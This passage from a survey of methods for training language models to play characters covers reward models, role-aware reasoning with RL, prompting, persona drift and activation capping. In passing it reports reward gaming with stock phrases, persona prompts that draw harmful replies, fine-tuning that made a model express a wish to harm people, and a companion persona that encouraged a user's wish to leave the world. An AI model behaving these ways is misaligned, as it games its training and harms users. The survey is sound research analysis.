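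The first version of the work reported a gain of about 13 percentage points over an ordinary reward model in role-play. The finished ChARM's judgments matched people's on 69.4% of pairs about a character's knowledge and 68.2% of pairs about its appeal. For characters new to the model, the figures were 64.4% and 62.6%. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the revised version, reports a role-play gain of 4.85%, which is the safer figure to rely on.

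The ChARM team used its scores to choose DPO pairs for two Qwen2.5 models. These are the resulting CharacterEval averages:

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary reward model | With the margin | With margin and self-labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.25 | 3.26 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.31 | 3.51 | 3.73 | 3.75 |

Nearly all of the smaller model's gain came from the margin, and the self-labelled data added almost nothing to either model. The ordinary reward model made the 7B model's characters more attractive and knowledgeable but lowered its conversational ability from 3.69 to 3.57, which the team calls a seesaw effect. *MOA* addresses this kind of trade-off in RL by training on several detailed rubrics at once.

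ChARM's gains were smaller on a second benchmark, scored by GPT-4o. The 7B model improved from 3.87 to 3.91 in Chinese and from 3.83 to 3.91 in English. Five human annotators judged replies in 200 conversations and preferred the 32B model to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-Pro-Character. Those three models are now old, but the result shows that people could see an improvement that an automated scorer had also found.

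### Whose taste the reward reflects

A consistent judge could still score polite characters higher. CPO would then always rank the most polite of Marta's 16 responses first, and RL would reinforce the politeness it was supposed to remove.

CPO's instructions to its judge make this a real possibility. Under them, the judge must focus on how much each reply appeals to the user. The instructions list seven criteria, only one of which is consistency with the character. Others include whether the reply uses questions to stimulate the user's curiosity and whether it provokes physical reactions such as a knowing smile. A reply as short as "No. Tuesday." would do badly on most of the criteria.

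A sample conversation from a CPO-trained model suggests what this can lead to. The character is Sun Wukong, the Monkey King, whose profile describes him as rebellious and contemptuous of authority. He flicks a peach stone at a young attendant and soon attacks with his staff. The attendant begs for mercy and flatters him. By the end, Sun Wukong pats the attendant's shoulder, offers lessons and promises an outing to the heavenly peach banquet. This change is consistent with accommodation drift, but a vain trickster might well soften towards a flatterer, so the scene isn't necessarily out of character.

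ChARM's training data could teach a similar lesson. In one published pair, a boy asks Doraemon, the robot cat from a Japanese comic, for a gadget to help him pass an exam. Doraemon grumbles but lends it to him in the preferred reply, and refuses in the rejected one. This preference fits the character, who usually gives in. But the team also made rejected replies worse to create clearer contrasts, and two of its methods turned the refusal into "I'm not helping you this time" and removed the stage directions. A reward model trained on many such examples may learn to score plain, short refusals as bad acting.

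CharacterEval and CharacterBench both include empathy in their averages, so a well-played cold character could lose marks unless the scorer makes allowances. On the GPT-4o-scored test, ChARM training lowered the 7B model's empathy score in English from 3.90 to 3.65. The drop counts against the model, though less empathy would improve the portrayal of some characters.

Models used as judges may also fail to recognize which character is speaking. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a two-line exchange and asked which of several people spoke the second line. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The gap would be smaller on ordinary dialogue, because the team removed cases that were easy for another language model. Fine-tuning the judges on role-play data didn't help, but models trained to reason did better.

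A judge's performance seems to depend on the kind of data it is trained on. Ding and colleagues trained a judge called RoleRM on human rankings of replies, supplemented with other preference data, and it reached 88.3% on their benchmark. Judges can therefore be trained to do better than current ones. RoleRM's lowest score, 80.3%, was for consistency with the role, but this was still about ten points above the best general reward model.

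Even that benchmark may leave out the hardest cases. Its annotators compared replies on role-play qualities and on general ones, including helpfulness, and kept a pair only if the better reply was no worse on any of them. Read literally, this rule excludes any pair in which the reply truer to Marta's character is less helpful. Human raters also tend to favour agreeable replies, so they aren't a neutral standard. CPO's students and ChARM's annotators judged mixed sets of characters, so their overall preferences don't show whether they rewarded cold characters for being cold.

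A more direct approach is to penalise blandness. *CRPO* (2026) gives separate rewards for handling the situation and for style, because ordinary GRPO can make a character's voice bland. It also uses generic replies as negative examples, so a character has to sound different from them to score well. This should help when Marta talks like a customer-service agent, but it does less to stop the Monkey King from giving in, because he can give in and still sound like himself.

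## Training models to reason in character, and how they game the reward

The rewards described so far score what a character says. Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply, usually where the user can't see it, and a developer can train that reasoning too. If the hidden reasoning behind Marta's reply is about how to satisfy the customer, the reply will probably satisfy him, even if the wording is gruff.

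### Why ordinary reasoning flattens a character

Models mostly learn step-by-step reasoning from mathematics and programming, so they tend to reason like an assistant solving a problem. Before answering the man who wants his clock on Friday, a model might write, "The customer is disappointed. I should explain the delay, apologise and offer Tuesday." This plan would suit a help desk, but it includes none of Marta's thoughts.

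Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, compared 17 models with and without reasoning on six role-play benchmarks. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. Models built for reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, generally did poorly. The team examined cases where reasoning had hurt Qwen2.5-7B and identified two causes: attention diversion, in which the model concentrates on the problem and neglects the role, and style drift, in which the formal style of the reasoning carries over into the reply.

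The effect can be subtle. When GPT-4-Turbo played the pirate Jack Sparrow and was told that his boat had been stolen, its answer without reasoning was "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced." With reasoning, it answered that he would steal her back, which is less funny but hardly out of character. All these models are also old now.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, provide a more direct test. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on role-play replies and reasoning written by a reasoning model, then changed how much the trained model reasoned. To make it reason for longer, they replaced the marker that ends the reasoning with a word such as "wait". These are the average scores, out of 5, on CharacterBench:

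| Training and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|
| Original role-play data, no reasoning | 3.19 |
| Reasoning model's data, ordinary reasoning | 3.57 |
| Same model, reasoning suppressed | 3.49 |
| Same model, forced to reason longer | 3.05 |
| Role-aware reasoning | 3.69 |

Forcing a model to reason past its usual stopping point lowered one measure of consistency with the character's attributes from 4.14 to 2.58, and human-likeness from 2.68 to 2.14. The score for stable morality rose from 4.78 to 4.96. A model slipping back into the assistant's personality would produce this pattern, but forcing longer reasoning may also damage replies for other reasons. Ordinary reasoning of the usual length helped slightly.

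The team's remedy, shown in the last row of the table, was to tell the reasoning model to think as the character, with that character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives, and to train Llama to imitate the results. A second stage used pairs of examples to teach Llama to reason factually in analytical scenes and more vividly in emotional ones. This scored 0.12 points higher than ordinary reasoning. Most of the improvement over the original data remained even with reasoning suppressed, so it probably came from better example replies.

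This is still imitation of another model's thoughts. Three methods from 2026 train the reasoning with RL instead.

### Character-R1

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Character-R1*, wanted rewards that a program could check. Before replying, their model must choose what to focus on from ten categories, such as knowledge, style, emotion and memory. It then writes a short note under each category it has chosen. The program gives three rewards:

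- **Focus:** whether the chosen categories exactly match the labelled answer.
- **Attributes:** how many words the notes share with the labelled notes.
- **Reference:** how much the reply's wording overlaps with a reference reply.

Some characters naturally earn higher rewards than others, so the team sorted characters into seven groups with similar profiles. It adjusted each reward by the group's running mean and spread, then combined them:

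R = 0.4 × focus + 0.2 × attributes + 0.2 × reference

The team then used R as the reward in GRPO. After training on only 650 examples, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3.73 to 3.83 on CharacterBench and Llama 3.2 3B from 3.68 to 3.80. On SocialBench, which tests social understanding mainly with multiple-choice questions, Qwen rose from 0.727 to 0.769 and Llama from 0.633 to 0.645.

The CharacterBench gains count for less because the training examples came from that benchmark and the ten categories match the qualities it scores. Removing the focus reward lowered Qwen's score to 3.78, so about half of the gain remained. Qwen improved most on memory and factual accuracy, while its human-likeness fell slightly.

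One published example shows how little the reasoning resembles a character's thoughts. Xiaoming sells sweet potatoes in Ho Chi Minh City and has just told a user that she has no holidays. When the user suggests that her work must be flexible, the model's notes include "Encourage user to continue" and "Understanding and supportive", which are an assistant's aims rather than a tired street vendor's. Xiaoming then replies, "I have to take care of my business, it's not that flexible." The reference reply contains the first eight words of her answer in the same order.

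In a second, more worrying example, a villainous talking cake is asked what she used to be and says she was a "fresh cream fruit cake". Tang and colleagues credit the model with retrieving a precise detail of her history, but fresh cream and fruit are mentioned in the reference reply, not in her profile or the conversation. The model may have guessed, but it more likely learned the answer during training. Rewarding overlap with a reference encourages that kind of memorising.

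### CRPO

*CRPO*, from some of the same researchers, builds on Character-R1's rewards but separates task success from style. GRPO rewards a reply for being better than the others in its group, even if they are all bland. Suppose Marta's replies usually score 0.6 for style, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but every reply in one group is bland and scores 0.2 or 0.3. GRPO rewards a reply that scores 0.3. CRPO compares that reply with Marta's own history, which gives it an advantage of (0.3 − 0.6) / 0.1 = −3, so training discourages it.

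The method therefore compares task scores within the group and style scores with the character's running average:

A = 0.55 × A_task + 0.45 × A_style

For its generic negative example, CRPO has the model write one reply in each group without the character's profile. According to the description, the style scores are then normalised again within the group, which is puzzling. Taken literally, this would cancel the comparison with Marta's history, because subtracting the same number from every score and dividing them all by another doesn't change how they compare with each other.

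CRPO also adjusts how far training can move from the original model based on how hard a character is to learn. It estimates difficulty from the original model's entropy on the character's dialogue, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. When entropy is high, CRPO lets training move further from the original model than it does for easier characters.

A separate entropy measure compares the probabilities of the in-character and generic replies. When the two are about equally likely, the model doesn't clearly distinguish them, and CRPO makes a smaller update. The listed setting for this reduction is 0.02, which would shrink the update by at most 2%.

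Training raised Qwen3-8B's CharacterBench score from 3.70 to 4.04, compared with 3.83 for ordinary GRPO. Separating the rewards mattered most, since the score fell to 3.81 without it. The score was 3.96 without the entropy adjustments and 3.94 without the generic reply. Llama 3.2 3B gained less, rising from 3.68 to 3.83. On SocialBench, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.769 to 0.802 and Llama from 0.633 to 0.699.

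On both models, CRPO scored lower than GRPO and the untrained model for human-likeness and engagement. These scores contradict the paper's claims. *CRPO* presents its results as a way to fix bland characters and reports a lead over GRPO in believability. Its gains came mainly from memory, consistency and emotion. CRPO also used 650 CharacterBench examples for training, and its version of the talking cake mentions the same fresh cream and fruit.

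### Psy-CoT and RAPO

*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* combines two methods. Psy-CoT sets out how the model should reason, and RAPO changes how it learns from the reward.

Psy-CoT has the model reason in the first person, in three steps. The character reads the situation and the other speaker's intentions, then works out their own feelings and how much to show, and finally picks a short-term aim. Marta might notice that the customer is close to pleading, feel sorry for him, resent feeling sorry, and decide to end the conversation. The instructions tell the model to keep the character's biases and allow poor decisions, which suits a stubborn character much better than notes about being supportive.

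The reward is a weighted sum:

R = α × format + β × thinking + γ × answer, with α + β + γ = 1

A program checks the format, and Qwen3-30B scores the thinking and the answer. The judge is supposed to check that the answer carries out the plan, but the published instructions for scoring the thinking tell it not to evaluate the answer. As written, they would let Marta plan to refuse, then give in when she answers, without losing marks for the thinking. The instructions for scoring the answer also favour replies that invite the conversation to continue, although a pointed remark counts as an invitation.

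Structured reasoning by itself doesn't reliably improve role-play. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to use Psy-CoT raised its scores on CoSER's test and CharacterBench by 5.2% and 4.2%, but the same prompting lowered Qwen2.5-14B's CharacterBench score from 3.77 to 3.68.

### How stock phrases earn the same reward

The RAPO paper reports reward gaming, in which a model raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. During RL, the models kept producing stock actions, thoughts and remarks about as often as ones specific to the role. Because GRPO gives stock and specific phrases equal credit, the effect builds up over training.

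The scores on CoSER's test are consistent with this. GPT-4o-mini judged the test, so the training judge's tastes didn't set these scores directly.

| Model and score | Untrained | Psy-CoT with GRPO | Psy-CoT with RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 41.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, character fidelity | 37.4 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 42.1 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, character fidelity | 35.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 |
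| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 31.7 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, character fidelity | 30.2 | 35.1 | 34.0 |

Both Qwen models improved overall after GRPO training but became less faithful to their characters. The untrained models had replied without Psy-CoT, so the new style of reasoning could have caused some of the decline in faithfulness.

RAPO tries to separate stock phrases from specific ones by measuring the effect of the profile on each token. It runs the model on the same reply with and without the profile P, and compares the entropy H at each position:

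I = H(without P) − H(with P)

If I is between −0.1 and 0.1, the token counts as generic and keeps a weight of 1. For other tokens, if the reply has a positive advantage, RAPO raises the weight by the absolute value of I, capped at 0.2. If the advantage is negative, RAPO lowers the weight by up to 0.1, so that a failed attempt at playing the character is penalized less.

Suppose Marta's reply is "(sighs) No. Tuesday." and the judge scores it highly. Two of its tokens are "sighs" and the marker that ends the reply. For simplicity, assume the model chooses only between "sighs" and "nods" at the first, and between ending the reply and adding an apology at the second. Without the profile, each option has a probability of 50%. With the profile, which describes Marta as curt, the probability of "sighs" rises to 60% and that of ending the reply rises to 90%.

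| Token | H without profile | H with profile | I | Weight, good reply | Weight, bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sighs | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| end marker | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

RAPO gives the end marker 20% more credit than the sigh, so over many replies the model should learn Marta's brevity faster than it learns to sigh.

The measure has two weaknesses for a character like Marta: it depends on the model's uncertainty at a position, and it does not depend on which token the model chose. If Marta had apologised instead of stopping, and the judge had still scored the reply highly, the first token of the apology would also have received a weight of 1.2.

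The measure can also miss changes in behavior that leave entropy the same, as the team acknowledges. Suppose the model would apologise 90% of the time without the profile and stop 90% of the time with it. The entropy is 0.325 in both cases, so I is zero and RAPO treats the end marker as generic, even though the behavior has reversed. Such reversals seem most likely with a disagreeable character, because the profile asks for the opposite of the assistant's habits.

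The filter is loose, since at the chosen threshold it counted 50.5% of tokens in a sample of training examples as role-specific. Under GRPO, the model's output became steadily less varied. RAPO's lighter penalties prevented this, which may account for part of its benefit.

RAPO also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 3.64 to 3.75 on CharacterBench and from 3.09 to 3.33 on CharacterEval, compared with 3.68 and 3.29 for GRPO. Removing Psy-CoT lowered RAPO's score on CoSER's test from 47.7 to 44.7 but barely changed its CharacterBench score. Five doctoral students, judging 20 scenes for each model, preferred RAPO to the untrained models 70% of the time and to other RL methods 55–60% of the time.

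Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still did better on CoSER's own test. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on CoSER's data scored 49.0, with 45.2 for character fidelity. But it scored below the model without fine-tuning on both other benchmarks, which supports the team's view that SFT generalises less well.

### Where the three methods can be compared

All three methods have CharacterBench scores, but they share few models:

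| Model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Character-R1 | 3.70 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | CRPO | 3.70 | 4.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Character-R1 | 3.68 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CRPO | 3.68 | 3.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Character-R1 | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Psy-CoT with RAPO | 3.64 | 3.75 |

In direct comparisons, CRPO clearly beat Character-R1 on Qwen3-8B and barely beat it on Llama. Character-R1 and RAPO improved Qwen2.5-7B by about the same amount, but in separate studies that gave the untrained model different scores. RAPO's gain is arguably more impressive because its 30,000 training examples came from other datasets. CRPO and RAPO can't be ranked because no CharacterBench result covers both on the same model. Only RAPO has results on CoSER's test and CharacterEval, and only CRPO and Character-R1 have results on SocialBench.

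None of the three studies tests disagreeable characters separately. The closest test is SocialBench's questions on negative social preferences, which concern conflict in groups. CRPO raised Llama's score on these from 0.669 to 0.775 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.870 to 0.852. Character-R1 raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.802 to 0.824, the same score SFT achieved. A Llama model trained on CoSER's data scored 0.734 on positive preferences but only 0.159 on negative ones, so an average can hide a serious weakness. A good score on the negative questions shows only that a model understands how such a character would behave, because the model doesn't have to stay hostile throughout a conversation.

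CRPO also raised Qwen3-8B's empathy score on CharacterBench from 2.81 to 3.35, which would not be an improvement for a cold character. The poisonous cake is the only villain among the detailed examples, and the question put to her is about the days when she was kind.

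## The view that characters are better left to prompts

CPO and Character-R1 raised role-play scores by less than 0.2 points out of five, and some models trained to reason in character became less faithful to their roles. Sceptics can fairly question whether such small gains justify training. A persona prompt costs almost nothing, and they argue that a good one works nearly as well. They also argue that an ordinary assistant playing a cruel character is safer than a model whose own personality has changed.

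### A comparison that fine-tuning lost

In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) tested whether training adds anything beyond prompting. They used LoRA to make two fine-tuned versions each of two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, with twice as many added weights in one version as in the other. The training data were about 582,000 short texts labelled with the writer's Myers-Briggs type. The Myers-Briggs test is a popular personality test that sorts people into 16 types using four either-or traits, and psychologists often criticise it as unreliable.

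Each version, including the untuned originals, then wrote 225 conversations between two speakers with assigned types. In these conversations, colleagues decided who should lead a meeting, relief workers planned how to distribute medical supplies, and neighbours argued in a supermarket because one of them wouldn't wear a mask. Three LLM judges inferred each speaker's type from the conversations. The table shows how often they were right.

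| Trait | Ministral, untuned | Ministral, fine-tuned | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert or extravert | 60% | 45–46% | 53% | 43–46% |
| Sensing or intuitive | 62% | 50–52% | 60% | 53–55% |
| Thinking or feeling | 82% | 73–74% | 79% | 76–78% |
| Judging or perceiving | 76% | 63–69% | 73% | 67% |

Krabbe and Shi conclude that the fine-tuned models were no better at role-playing personalities. This understates their result, since the untuned models did better in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15.

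However, the judges agreed poorly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they never reached the 0.8 that researchers usually want before drawing firm conclusions. For sensing versus intuition, their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.16, so that row of the table is very weak evidence. Still, random disagreement wouldn't normally favour the untuned model every time.

The training data is a bigger reason for caution. Most of it was forum posts. Only about 13% was dialogue, and an automatic classifier assigned the dialogue's personality labels. In one conversation, a speaker tells the other to stop making excuses and then signs off with "Love you lots!", which Krabbe and Shi attribute to the style of social media. Yu and colleagues also found that training on dialogue that didn't match its profiles made Mistral Nemo worse. The result shows that poorly matched data can be worse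 than none, but it is weak evidence about methods with better data, such as *Open Character Training*, whose characters were harder to break than prompted ones.

### Building a reply in stages

A developer can also do much more with prompts than write one description at the top of a conversation. *Test-Time-Matching* (Zhan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that separates a character's personality, memory and way of speaking, and handles each in its own step. A language model first extracts all three from a novel. The system then produces each reply in three stages.

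Suppose Marta the clockmaker came from a novel and a customer asked her to have his clock ready on Friday. In the first stage, the model uses only her personality and background to write a reply in no particular style, such as "I will not have it ready on Friday." In the second, the system searches a database built from the book, finds that the missing spring arrives on Monday, and corrects or expands the draft. In the third, it looks up things Marta has said that resemble the draft and rewrites it sentence by sentence in her manner.

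Zhan and colleagues ran this system on Qwen3-32B without changing the model's weights. Twelve members of the public and five linguistics experts rated conversations with characters from well-known novels out of 10:

| Method | Persona, public | Persona, experts | Conversation quality, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Time-Matching, Qwen3-32B | 7.26 | 6.43 | 6.30 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 6.50 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
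| CoSER 70B, fine-tuned | 6.31 | 6.07 | 5.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.99 | 6.10 | 6.40 |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison, because the underlying model is the same. Test-Time-Matching raised the model's persona score by 0.8 points with the public and 1.0 with the experts. Its lead over CoSER is harder to interpret, because CoSER started from an older model, could play only the three English-language characters out of the six, and didn't have a searchable copy of the book. Each method was also tested in only one conversation per character, lasting four to six rounds.

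The staged system needs several calls to the model for every reply, and raters found the long replies tiring. Zhan and colleagues themselves say that prompts alone are often not enough for immersive role-play, so their system isn't evidence that a simple persona prompt is sufficient.

It also doesn't fix the main problem with Marta. In the first stage, an assistant model drafts what she will do, and the third stage only changes how she says it. If she promises the clock by Friday in the draft, the final version will sound very much like Marta, but she will still give in.

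### Correcting drift during the conversation

Prompts can also correct a character partway through a conversation. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which four models played pupils with moderate or severe ADHD. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated the pupil on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. A falling score meant the pupil was losing the symptoms the prompt described.

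| Added prompt | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full persona prompt again | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instruction about specific behavior | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column leaves out the early part of the conversation, before any added prompt could have an effect. That is why the score in the bottom row still fell by almost eight points.

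A separate model wrote the behavior-specific instructions. It read the persona, the last four turns and a list of symptoms that had become too weak or too strong, then told the pupil in two to four sentences what to change. An equivalent instruction for Marta might read, "You have apologised twice. Stop explaining the delay."

When the model was corrected mattered less than what the correction contained. Some conversations received a reminder or a full persona prompt on a fixed schedule, and others received one only when the score had moved by about 4.3 points. Waiting for drift gave no overall advantage, perhaps because the character had already drifted by the time the correction arrived.

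The 87% figure is the best evidence for the sceptics, because it suggests that a model late in a conversation can still play the character if told exactly what is going wrong. But the same 18 symptoms guided the corrections and measured their success, so the pupils' questionnaire scores may have improved more than their behaviour in general. The target was the pupil's own score after four turns, which could also have been wrong from the start. Leins and colleagues didn't compare prompts with training, and their best method needs a monitor throughout the conversation. For a stubborn character, the monitor would have to notice when the model gives in, which LLM judges may not do reliably.

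### What famous names add to the scores

Most role-play tests use famous characters, and a model told to play Hermione Granger can draw on what it has read about her. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) measured how much this helps. They replaced the character's name in the prompt with an anonymous label, then put the name back before scoring so the scorer wouldn't react to its absence.

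On CharacterEval's measures of character consistency, GPT-4o's score fell from 2.88 to 2.79 out of 5. The largest drop, from 2.84 to 2.61, was in behavior. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 3.25 to 3.23, which wasn't statistically significant, and Llama 3.1 405B's didn't fall. On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, replies written with the name won more often than anonymous ones.

The measured effect is modest and depends on the model, but the true effect may be larger. Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character being played, so a model could still recognize Harry Potter from the names of his friends, Ron and Hermione.

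They then added each character's Myers-Briggs type to the anonymous prompts, with a short explanation of the categories. GPT-4o's consistency score rose from 2.80 to 2.98 when the model had worked out the types itself, and types that fans had voted for helped somewhat less. Llama's score barely moved. CPO raised CharacterEval's overall average by at most 0.07 points over SFT. The models and the parts of the test were different, but a sceptic could reasonably say that a few lines of prompt sometimes improve scores as much as a training run does.

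Peng and Chen tested only prompted models, so any lesson about fine-tuning is an inference. Training on novels could teach a model more about their characters, and a test with the same characters would then measure memory as well as acting. An example in Character-R1, where a model playing a talking cake mentioned fresh cream and fruit that weren't in its prompt, shows how this can happen. But memory can't explain all the reported gains, since CoSER also improved on books it hadn't trained on and PersonaArena used invented people.

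The same doubt applies to prompting. Test-Time-Matching did well with six famous characters, including Hermione, Dumbledore and Elizabeth Bennet. A model playing a new character such as Marta has only the description to work from, so prompting may work less well for her than it did in these tests.

### One character chosen from many

The safety argument for prompts depends on what assistant training does to a model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, as several earlier writers had suggested, that a base model can already simulate a huge range of characters, and that further training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits.

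If this is right, a developer can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would give that reply to that message. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like that person. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, since someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The wider change didn't occur when the user's message in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code.

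Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns acting if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

By this reasoning, the two kinds of character fine-tuning carry different risks. In role-play fine-tuning, Marta's profile stays in the context, so a rude line is evidence of a good performance. In character training, the developer deliberately removes the description, so a rude line becomes evidence that the Assistant is rude. The persona selection model is therefore a strong argument against giving an assistant a hostile default personality, but a much weaker one against training it on scenes from a play.

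Studies of models' internal activations offer some support. In GPT-4o, training that made the model misbehave also strengthened an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The training seems to have drawn on a type of character already represented in the model. However, Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything a model does, or whether the underlying network could develop goals of its own.

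One of their experiments is awkward for people who would leave characters to prompts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one Claude tends to prefer and one it strongly avoids. Claude had to continue the user's message by giving the result of the toss. In one example, it assigned 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of the message, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability.

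One possible explanation is that the Assistant's preferences leak into text the model writes in other voices. If so, Marta's lines could show some of the Assistant's character no matter how well the developer describes her.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* offers a way to measure how far a model has moved from its default character. Its three models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of the 275 roles, a model answered 240 questions under five different persona prompts, and the researchers kept only the answers in which an LLM judge found that it had really taken on the role. The average activations over those answers form the role's vector. The axis is the difference between the ordinary assistant's average and that of the roles:

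v = (average for the assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

To locate a new reply, they calculate how far its activations h extend along v, written ⟨h, v⟩. A high value means the model's internal state resembles the assistant's.

They then ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects, with no persona prompt. Models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with programming or writing, and moved away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position. Technical questions and requests for checklists kept the model near the assistant, while emotional confessions and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

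This helps explain why characters revert to the assistant's behaviour. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who arranges insider trading, and at first it gave unethical advice freely. Its activations began far from the assistant's, but returned to the normal range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Luz de Araujo and colleagues likewise found that characters faded faster when users set them tasks. Marta's customers mostly ask practical questions, which could make her more like the assistant even if nobody objects to her manner.

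Distance from the assistant is a poor measure of stubbornness, though. When a simulated user became attached to Llama, the model largely stopped acting as the assistant and began to act as a devoted companion. It became so accommodating that it eventually encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind.

### How safe an assistant in costume is

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody has asked it to play a character, but prompting a model to play one can weaken them too. *The Assistant Axis* tested prompts that tell a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. With these prompts, models that had not been retrained to play the characters gave harmful replies 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same requests without the persona.

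Roles farther from the assistant were generally riskier, but the kind of role also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demons gave more harmful answers.

The proposed safeguard, activation capping, works while the model is writing. It sets a minimum value τ for the position along the axis and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

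Suppose v has length 1, τ is 4 and the current position is 1. The minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 4. If the position is 6, the minimum is 0 and the formula changes nothing.

The researchers applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, although Anthropic reports roughly 50% in its summary of the work. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed.

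### Whether the assistant limits its characters

People who train characters can reply that if the traits that make a character hostile lie far from the assistant persona, keeping a model near that persona may also limit how hostile, or how unlike an assistant, its characters can be. The model would then be safer partly because it was worse at playing characters.

Some of the evidence supports this. The researchers gave models 50 roles that already resemble the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked them who they were. Qwen, told to be a debugger, answered that it was Qwen, developed by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Pushing further made some models' responses mystical and theatrical, so moving away from the assistant isn't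 enough to produce a good performance. According to Anthropic, pushing in the opposite direction made models more resistant to role-play prompts.

*The Assistant Axis* doesn't directly test whether capping has this effect on characters. None of its four ability tests involves role-play, so the finding that capping preserves abilities doesn't cover acting. The nearest evidence is a rerun of the insider-trading conversation with the cap on. Qwen still accepted the role of the broker, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. This is welcome when the user wants a fake passport, but it would ruin a villain in a harmless story.

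The choice of τ makes the effect harder to predict. The researchers set it at the 25th percentile of a large collection of mostly in-character replies, which suggests that the cap would not affect most characters. They also describe this value as roughly the assistant's own average, which would mean that the cap affects nearly every character. These descriptions are hard to reconcile because the researchers also place the assistant near one end of the range.

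A direct test would run CoSER's scenes with and without the cap and score the hostile characters separately. If the cap lowered their scores, a developer could switch it off for fiction, but the model would then lose the cap's protection while playing the characters most likely to make it necessary.

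## Can training produce hostile, selfish or stubborn characters?

Few role-play tests score hostile characters separately from kind ones. *Too Good to be Bad* introduced the main one that does, a benchmark called Moral RolePlay that groups characters by how moral they are. All 18 models it ranked were general-purpose and worked from a persona prompt, so their scores show what training would have to improve but not whether training can improve it.

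### How prompted models play villains

The benchmark takes its characters and scenes from CoSER's books. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed each character at one of four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists who put their own interests first, and villains who set out to cause harm. The test set has 800 characters, 200 from each level. A model receives a character's profile, a scene, and an instruction to perform the part as an expert actor.

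An LLM judge then lists the ways in which the performance contradicts the character's traits and rates each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dm + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severity ratings, Dm is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates characters with more lines, who have more chances to go wrong. Suppose a villain speaks twice and the judge finds two faults, rated 3 and 2. Then D is 5, Dm is 3 and T is 2, so the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.5.

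| Level | Mean score | Share of characters in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

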